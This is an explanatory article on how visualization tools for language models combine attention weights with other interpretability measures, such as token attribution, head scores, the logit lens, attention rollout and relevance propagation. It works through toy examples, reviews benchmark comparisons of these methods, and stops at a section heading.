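# Combining attention weights with other interpretability measures in visualization tools for language models

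## What attention weights are and what other measures can be shown with them

Visualization tools for language models show what happens inside a model as it turns input text into an output word. The best-known visualizations show attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each piece of a text draws on each earlier piece. A user might see that the model linked "she" to "nurse", but can't tell from the weights alone whether that link affected the output. Since about 2019, researchers have disputed how far attention weights explain a model's predictions. Newer tools therefore show attention together with other measures, such as how much each input word affected the output, or what the model would have predicted halfway through its computation. Users need to know how each measure is calculated to interpret these combined views.

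### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a teaching tool that runs the small model GPT-2 in a web browser. Its example text, "Data visualization empowers", becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models follow the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need*.

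Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within a position, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) put it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the output of every earlier layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

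The attention part of each layer has several heads that run in parallel, 8 in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. This helps tool builders because they can identify what each head adds to the residual stream separately.

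### One head, worked through

From the residual stream of each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In the analogy that Cho and colleagues use, the current token's query identifies which preceding tokens hold relevant information, the keys are what the query is matched against, and the values are the information itself. For all tokens at once, the computation is

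$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

In a toy example, an attention head processes the text "the cat sat". Each query and key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, and each value has two. The query of "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
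|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.90) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| sat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

The dot product multiplies the query and key position by position and adds the results, which for "cat" gives 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each scaled dot product, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each of these values by their sum, so the weights add up to 1.

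The division by 2 keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, "cat" would get a weight of 0.87. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer keys produce larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where the gradients, the signal the model learns from, become extremely small.

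A model that generates text also uses a mask to keep each token from drawing on later ones. The mask sets the later tokens' dot products to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights 0. "The" comes first, so it can attend only to itself, with weight 1. The mask makes the head's full attention map a triangle.

Next the head adds up the last column of the table, which gives (0.91, 0.90). Although "the" received only 9% of the attention, it supplied the entire second number, more than "cat" supplied to the first, because its value vector has a much larger magnitude. The output projection then converts the result into a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream. If the output matrix passes the first number on unchanged and shrinks the second to a tenth, "the" adds only 0.09 to the stream and "cat" is ahead again with 0.67. Within a single head, the value vectors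 and the output projection can thus each make a token's contribution differ from its attention weight.

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. An attention map shows only the result of the QK circuit.

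### How BertViz draws the weights

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool with three views of these weights. The head view, which Vig adapted from a 2017 tool by Llion Jones, prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Colour identifies the head, and thicker lines show larger attention weights. For the toy head, a thick line would run from "sat" to "cat" and a barely visible one to "the".

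Vig used this view to look for gender bias in GPT-2. The model was given "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by a sentence beginning with "She" or "He". It continued the sentence as though the nurse were speaking when the pronoun was "She", and as though the doctor were speaking when it was "He". One head matched this pattern, with "She" attending strongly to "nurse" and "He" attending more to "doctor".

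Finding such a head is tedious in a large model. BERT-Large, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention maps for every text. The model view shows these maps as thumbnails in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head. A user who wants to compare two sentences can scan the grid for a cross-hatch shape, which indicates a head that connects one sentence to the other.

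For one selected token, the neuron view shows the query vector, each key vector, their element-by-element products, the dot products and the softmax. For "sat" and "cat" in the toy example, the products are 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the first vector position accounts for half of the dot product. In one GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance, Vig traced most of the fading to a handful of vector positions. The head's queries barely changed from token to token, which suggests that its attention depends largely on distance rather than content.

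None of the three views shows what the model computes after the softmax. Vig acknowledged that attention may have limited value for explaining individual predictions, and suggested displaying the value vectors and letting users manipulate the model as future work.

### What the other measures add

**Token attribution** scores how much each input token contributed to one chosen output, such as the probability of a particular next word. The method that needs the least computation uses the gradient, or slope, which measures how much the output would change if a token's input vector changed slightly. The gradient can mislead where the output has levelled off. For example, if an output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs, the slope at an input of 2 is zero, even though the input produced the entire output.

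Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by collecting slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. For text the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The score for input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the average slope in the example is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. However, the method is slow. *Week 7*, Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, says it takes roughly 50 to 300 runs of the model and warns that a different baseline can change the scores dramatically.

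Removal means deleting or masking one token at a time, running the model again and recording how far the probability of the output falls. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is" and 0.3 once "France" is removed, "France" scores 0.5. This measures an actual change in the output, but the altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Also, when two tokens carry the same information, deleting only one of them may change the output very little.

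**Head scores** summarize each head as a single number, so that a user can sort thousands of heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name from the AI company Anthropic. The tool plots each head as a dot and lets the user choose which scores to put on the axes. One of these is the induction score. When a text contains token A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B. The induction score is a head's average attention weight on such pairs. The tool's code page, Anthropic's *headvis*, also lists a previous-token score and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. The weights for "sat" have an entropy of 1.2 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the head had divided its attention evenly.

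Pattern scores show which heads have a known pattern. An importance score measures how much worse the model does at a task without the head, and a head with a textbook pattern may be unimportant. Pattern scores also miss similar patterns. Luger and colleagues found heads that perform a looser kind of induction, for instance on rhymes, which the induction score does not track because it counts only literal repeats.

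**The logit lens** takes the residual stream $h$ after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to get $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$. This is the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer, and a table of these predictions by layer shows when an answer emerges. Early layers often yield gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the paper's refinement, the tuned lens, gave interpretable predictions in earlier layers.

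In 2026 Anthropic researchers proposed another refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix, averaged over a thousand prompts, that translates the coordinates of an intermediate layer into those of the last. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested it on GPT-2 small and medium and found the logit lens better at 33 of 34 layers. The Jacobian lens may need a larger model than these, which date from 2019, since Anthropic's examples come from the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the result is a reason not to treat it as a drop-in replacement for the logit lens.

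**Features** describe what a vector represents. A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers train an auxiliary network to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million directions. Each direction is a feature and tends to stand for one recognizable thing, such as the country Zambia or an "ee" sound at the end of a line. Features can reveal information that earlier layers have moved to a token and that can't be inferred from the token's own text. Some tools use them to explain why a head attends where it does. The dictionary only approximates the model's vectors, so a feature list can leave things out.

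**Interventions** change a component of the model to test how it affects the output. A researcher might set a head's output to zero, or replace it with the output the same head produced on another text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from visualization towards such tests as a way to establish causes. For the GPT-2 head that linked "She" to "nurse", a researcher could remove the head and check whether the model still continued as though the nurse were speaking. Vig's paper visualizes the head's attention but does not run this test. If the continuation didn't change, the head might still matter, since another head could be carrying the same information.

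### Three ways to combine them

Suppose a tool shows each token's attention weight in the toy head and the size of the token's contribution before the output projection. These values are 0.09 and 0.90 for "the", and both are 0.67 for "cat".

A tool can show attention weights and another measure side by side in two linked panels, so that a click on "the" in one panel highlights it in the other. Each measure keeps its own scale, and the user compares them. In HeadVis, which works this way, a user picks a dot from the scatter plot and sees the texts on which that head attends most strongly, a map that places similar internal vectors close together and, on request, the features involved. For one head, Luger and colleagues saw three unrelated behaviours in the attention patterns and then found three matching clusters on the map. For another head, the map showed no distinct clusters, and they had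 to turn to features. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals.

An overlay shows both measures in one drawing. Line width could show the attention weight and depth of colour the size of the contribution, which would give "cat" a thick line of medium shade and "the" a thin dark one. Users can see the mismatch without clicking, but a thin line is easy to overlook, and here it marks the larger contribution. BertViz already uses colour to tell heads apart, so a designer who wants colour to show a second measure has to stop using it for heads or show one head at a time.

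A tool can also merge the measures into one number. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector gives 0.90 for "the", 0.67 for "cat" and 0.24 for "sat", and the tool draws only those products. They are easy to read, but the user can no longer tell whether a large weight or a long value vector produced the 0.90. The ranking also depends on which steps the formula covers. If it includes the output projection of the toy head, "cat" moves back to first place. Merged scores can also combine layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, with an adjustment for the residual stream, to trace a late position back to the input tokens. Bau Lab cautions that this method assumes tokens mix linearly, and it ignores value vectors.

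### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it matches what the model computed. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that the gap between the two also exists in simpler models but is wider in language models because of their size and architecture. The drawing of "She" and "nurse" exactly records one head's weights. It is also a plausible explanation of why GPT-2 continued the text as it did, but it has not been tested for faithfulness.

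One way to check faithfulness is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the output changes more than when low-scoring tokens are deleted. Another is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the explanation looks much the same, it cannot depend on anything the model learned. Bau Lab reports that guided backpropagation, a gradient method, failed this test in a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, while plain gradients and integrated gradients passed.

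The same course notes recommend checking whether several methods agree, which is a natural use of a combined view. But agreement is weak evidence when the measures are calculated from the same values. A high induction score will always match the attention maps behind it, because the score is an average of their weights. Agreement is stronger evidence when removal, which doesn't use attention weights, picks out the same token as the attention map.

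## Turning attention weights into measures of influence

An attention weight can be a poor measure of a token's influence because it covers only one step of a long computation. It doesn't account for the vector that the head copies from the token, as in the toy head example, or for what later layers do with the result. A head can also attend to one word while using information from another. After the first few layers, the vector at "nurse" contains information that earlier heads moved there from other words, so a head that attends to "nurse" may be copying information about "doctor".

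*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little attention weights can reveal. It compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. When the model had a strong tendency to produce the word, the word's mention in the instruction received an attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few decisive heads could have differed without noticeably changing them. But a user who looked at averaged attention couldn't have told a failure from a success.

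### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words mattered to a prediction. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with an attention layer on top. The tasks were text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

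Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. Attention was often uncorrelated with the gradient measures.

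In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace also expected a change in the attention weights to change the prediction. To test this, they shuffled the weights at random. They also searched for, and often found, "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost unchanged. Suppose a model labels a film review as positive with most of its attention on "brilliant", and would do the same with most of its attention on "and". Then the attention on "brilliant" can't be what produced the label.

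Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by their effect on the output, whatever earlier layers had done to those inputs. In classifiers for Yahoo questions and for IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, they set one input's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and computed the output again. Erasing the input with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, but the change was often tiny. In the classifiers that attend over whole sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer.

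Serrano and Smith then erased inputs one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking requires fewer erasures. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually required fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it did worse on. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better still. This product is an early example of a merged score.

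The results depended heavily on the encoder. In models without one, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. Models with a recurrent encoder kept their original decision long after losing the most heavily weighted inputs, apparently because the encoder had spread the useful information over many positions. If every position already encodes that a review is positive, where the model attends has little effect on its decision. This probably also explains some of Jain and Wallace's results, since their models were recurrent too.

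In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. The adversarial search could pick any weights for each text, so it didn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes this point by saying that attention provides an explanation, not the explanation. That paper predicts the laws relevant to a court case, then removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes.

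In place of the adversarial search, Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- Give all words equal weight. If accuracy holds up, the task doesn't need attention and can't show whether attention explains anything.
- Retrain the model from several random starting points, to see how much the weights vary by chance.
- Train a complete model to reproduce the original predictions while attending elsewhere.
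- Freeze the weights and hand them to a simpler network that sees each word without its context, then measure how well that network performs.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The learned weights must therefore contain some information about which words matter. This does not show that they are faithful, because weights that are informative across a dataset can still misrepresent what produced a particular prediction.

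Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute had missed the simpler question of what people want from attention as an explanation. Most want to know which input tokens were most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer. Token attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, exist for that purpose, so they saw no compelling reason to use attention instead. Their argument is strong on design grounds, because a gradient is computed from a chosen output back through the whole network, while an attention weight belongs to one head in one layer. Whether gradients also give better answers is an empirical question, and they have done less well in recent tests on language models than one might expect.

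### Current decoder models and the first token

The 2019 experiments don't transfer directly to current language models. Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention or the scaled dot product, and they studied only final attention layers. Results for the older models also varied by task. The 2021 review cites a study in which attention agreed with importance measures and human judgement on tasks with two input texts, but was not faithful on tasks with one.

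Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can move information between positions only through attention, so the model's output as a whole must depend on its attention weights. This strengthens the case for using them to measure influence. But a model with dozens of layers mixes information between positions far more thoroughly than a single recurrent encoder does. In its later layers, attention to a position should therefore be at least as unreliable a sign that the word there mattered.

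Current decoder models also introduce their own distortion, because many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. A head's weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the mask leaves the first token visible from every position. In one of their tests, models that could see only the most recent text broke down. Adding back the first four tokens restored them, and putting four line breaks there instead worked nearly as well. The models therefore need tokens in those positions, but the content of those tokens hardly matters.

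In an attention map, the sink appears as a bright first column that hides weaker links. A tool can leave the column out and rescale the rest, but then an almost idle head, such as one that gives 0.95 to the first token and spreads 0.05 over the others, looks as active as any other head. Gradient scores can also show the sink. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) saw raised scores for early tokens when a model continued a random series of numbers, and attributed this to attention sinks.

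### Weighting by the length of the value vector

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 that deals with much of this. Their score is the product of weight and vector length from the toy head, with the output projection included:

$$s_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $x_j$ is the head's input vector at token $j$. The function $f$ applies the head's value matrix, adds the bias $b_V$, and then applies the head's output projection. The score is the size of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream of token $i$ from token $j$.

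Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to "France", and the transformed value vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5. The scores are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the first token and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for "France". The first token has four times the attention weight, but "France" contributes more to the head's output. This reversal is common because sinks tend to have short value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, where heads gave high weights to the markers that separate sentences but copied little from them.

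The score's main weakness is that it measures a vector's length but not its direction. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 1.0 that point in opposite directions, the vectors cancel and the head adds nothing, but a tool would draw both links as strong. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the predicted word. The score covers one head at a time and still refers to positions rather than original words. Later contribution maps extend the idea to the residual stream and the normalization around the head.

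### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, addresses the mixing between layers. It averages the heads of each layer, which can hide a single decisive head, and adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, through which each token keeps its own vector:

$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}_1$$

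The last row of $R$ gives each input token's share in the final position. In an example with two tokens and two layers, the second token's attention weights in layer 1 are 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself, which become 0.3 and 0.7 after the adjustment. In layer 2 they are 0.2 and 0.8, which become 0.1 and 0.9. The first token's share is then 0.1 directly plus 0.9 × 0.3 through layer 1, or 0.37.

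Rollout assumes that the head outputs and the stream they join have equal weight, but in a real layer the head outputs may be much smaller or larger. It also leaves out the MLPs. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) note in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* that the model computes its attention weights before it emits a token, so raw attention and rollout are the same for every candidate token. They can't show why a model wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon".

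In decoder models, rollout also compounds the first-token problem. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later token gives the first a weight of 0.2 in each layer, a tenth of the remaining share moves to the first token per layer. After 32 layers, the other tokens together hold $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf brought the chosen output into the score in 2021. Their general method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the $H$ heads of a layer:

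$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the second step updates it at each layer from the first to the last.

The gradient accounts for direction, which the length score ignores. It equals the component of the transformed value vector along the direction that raises the chosen token's logit. In the example above, suppose the short vector from the first token points entirely in that direction and the long vector from "France" points mostly elsewhere, so that both have a component of 0.5. Multiplying by the attention weights gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the first token and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "France", so the first token leads again. If the component for "France" were 3, its product would be 0.6 and it would stay ahead. If the component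 were −3, "France" would be lowering the logit, but the score would show zero, so the display would hide this evidence against the output.

A gradient with respect to one weight also treats that weight as free to change alone, but the softmax shrinks the other weights when one increases. With both components at 0.5, moving attention from one token to the other wouldn't change the logit. The scores of 0.4 and 0.1 measure how much passed along each link, but they don't measure whether it mattered where the head attended.

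Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapted the idea to models that generate text. Their method, Grad-ELLM, takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, multiplies it by each token's weighted value vector, adds up the entries and sets negative totals to zero. It then combines the results over layers. They found softmax weights too sharply peaked, so they replaced them with query–key similarities rescaled from 0 to 1. Grad-ELLM therefore does not contain the model's own attention weights, and a tool that shows the score on an attention map should make this clear.

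### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the chosen token's logit and divides it among the numbers one layer back, then among those before them, until it reaches the input tokens. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ a trained weight, $z_j$ an output and $R$ the relevance. In practice, a small added term keeps the denominator away from zero. Unlike rollout, LRP passes through the MLPs, and its scores can be negative, so a display can mark tokens that count against the output.

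Attention is harder because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compare two solutions. A 2022 version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. It accounts for what a head copied but not for why it attended there. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half of each product's relevance to the value and half to the weight. It then passes the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys:

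$$R^{\text{in}}_i = x_i\left(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the scaled dot product for token $i$, $s_i$ is its attention weight and $R_i$ is the relevance that the weight received.

In the example with contributions of 0.4 and 0.1, the two weights receive 0.2 and 0.05, which sum to 0.25. The first bracket is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, and the second is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0. The queries and keys correctly get no relevance, because attending elsewhere would have made no difference. But 0.25 of the original 0.5 is lost, and bias terms absorb more. In three audio-visual language models, Cascone and colleagues found that the AttnLRP scores of all input positions typically accounted for only 18% to 33% of the logit. A heatmap of these scores can be used to rank input positions, but it doesn't show how the whole output divides among them.

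AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a plain gradient. This is an advantage for interactive tools over integrated gradients or removal, which need many passes. Arras and colleagues proved that a small change to the ordinary gradient calculation gives the same scores, and their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing toolbox.

### How the scores compare in tests

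Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran removal tests on six models, from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5-32B. The tasks were completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb). Disruption measures how much of the correct token's probability survives when the top-ranked input tokens become zero vectors. Recovery measures how much survives when only the top-ranked tokens remain. The total is recovery minus disruption, so higher is better. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

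| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

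Surprisingly, mean raw attention from the last token beats all three gradient methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task across the six models. The exception is Mistral-7B on factual statements, where integrated gradients score 28.42 against 23.66 for mean attention. These results undercut the assumption that any gradient score improves on raw attention, though they don't show that attention explains how the model reached its output.

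Rollout, by contrast, scored below random on factual statements in all six models, as did information flow routes, a method for tracing contributions through the layers. The drift towards early positions is a likely cause of rollout's low scores. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens from removal on this task, so a marker at the start of the text can't be the whole explanation, but the drift also favours the first ordinary words over later ones, regardless of their meaning.

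The team's own method came first in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its lead is largest on reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The method sends the chosen token's unembedding vector backwards through the values and MLPs and also through the queries and keys. Cascone and colleagues point out that, with default settings, an earlier version called Dual Path Attribution has the same rules as AttnLRP, so the bottom row is a fair indication of how AttnLRP would do.

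Huang and Chan found much smaller differences between methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They keep or zero each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its score, rather than removing the top tokens outright. They then measure how far the whole output distribution shifts. No method was clearly best when high-scoring tokens were kept. On one of the two models, raw attention averaged 0.461 and input × gradient 0.467, compared with 0.365 for random scores.

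When high-scoring tokens were removed, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models. On one model, it averaged 0.919, while raw attention averaged 0.768, below random scores at 0.779. Grad-ELLM's lead over attention comes almost entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with unusually large values. Over the other four datasets, attention averages 0.567, Grad-ELLM 0.550 and random scores 0.502, so the case for using this merged score instead of raw attention is weak.

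Arras and colleagues avoided removal by using a task with a known answer. A verb must agree with its subject, so an explanation of why the model chose "are" over "is" should highlight the subject. They used 29,000 sentences and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Score | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
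| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP, weights constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |

ALTI-Logit adds up what each layer contributes to the logit and traces the attention part back to the input tokens. In a test by Arras and colleagues, it scored best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP scored best on Llama, but they could not explain why. The plain gradient tied for first place on BERT and was barely better than chance on Llama, so a tool that supports several models can't rely on a method just because it worked on one of them. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form did so by using the subject, which is likely but still a judgement about what a good explanation should look like.

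Two other comparisons favour relevance propagation over gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures on benchmarks for instruction following, code, mathematics and agent tasks. Altering the highest-ranked tokens fixed every failure when the ranking came from AttnLRP or another LRP variant, but left some unfixed when it came from gradient scores. Cascone and colleagues replaced the sound of a video with silence, or its images with black frames, and checked whether each score predicted if the logit would rise or fall. AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit did about as well as their own method. Attention-based scores were less accurate, and gradient × input was near or below chance.

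None of these comparisons includes attention weighted by vector length or the original method of Chefer and colleagues. They also use fairly small open models, since every score here requires access to a model's internals. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters in Jantsch and colleagues' comparison and 70 billion in Huang and Chan's.

### Why removal tests can mislead

A removal test replaces the removed token with a placeholder, often a zero vector, which doesn't correspond to any word. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the token was important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a change to the input and training has prepared the model for inputs with that change. By this standard, gradients fail because small local slopes don't predict the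 effect of removing a whole word, and removal fails because the altered text is unlike the training data. Training a model on masked text would meet the second requirement, but users of existing models don't have that option.

The replacement may not be neutral either. When Cascone and colleagues silenced the audio given to the model MiniCPM-o 4.5, the logits of words for sounds rose by about 3 on average, although silence should have made those words less likely. A removal score would count the audio as evidence against those words, but the more natural reading is that the model treats silence as information.

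Models can also compensate for a removed input. When the same team silenced the audio for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio's contribution to words for the source of a sound, such as "baby", fell by 0.66, while the video's rose by 0.69, and the logit hardly changed. The removal score for audio would be about zero, although the audio had contributed to the original output. A method that correctly reported this contribution would score worse on the test.

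Some tests favor methods that give high scores to every token. Huang and Chan examined an earlier version of their measure, in which a token's score was its chance of staying in the text. Methods with high scores throughout keep more words, so the output changes less and they appear more faithful. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, and random scores were rated more faithful (0.132 against 0.089). Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Most methods then did better than random, but only when more than about half of the words remained.

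There are two ways to test a token's influence by removing it. The model can recompute its attention weights for the altered text, so the result includes any shift of attention to other tokens. Or the tester can freeze the weights at their original values, which isolates the loss of the removed token's content. A merged score that treats attention as fixed, such as weight times vector length, matches the second version more closely, so judging it by the first puts it at a disadvantage.

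Rankings of attribution methods can reverse between similar tests. Integrated gradients were the best of the three gradient methods in all 12 combinations that Jantsch and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues also replaced top-ranked tokens with zero vectors, but they used other models and tasks and replaced at most 20% of the tokens. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context, integrated gradients came last among the attribution methods on the two Llama and two Gemma models, and were about level with input × gradient on the two Qwen models. On Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients scored −0.69, compared with −1.12 for input × gradient and −0.23 for random removal (more negative is better).

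The same study shows a limitation of tests that remove tokens and record only the probability of the correct word. Its Fisher Scope measures how strongly each token affects the whole predicted distribution rather than any particular next word, yet it matched or beat methods that target the correct word in most settings. Removing a token that affects the whole distribution will also lower the probability of the correct word. A high score therefore shows that a method finds important tokens, but not that it can explain why the model chose one word over another. Testing for such an explanation requires comparing two candidate words, as Arras and colleagues did with the two verb forms.

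## Showing attention beside token attribution and head scores

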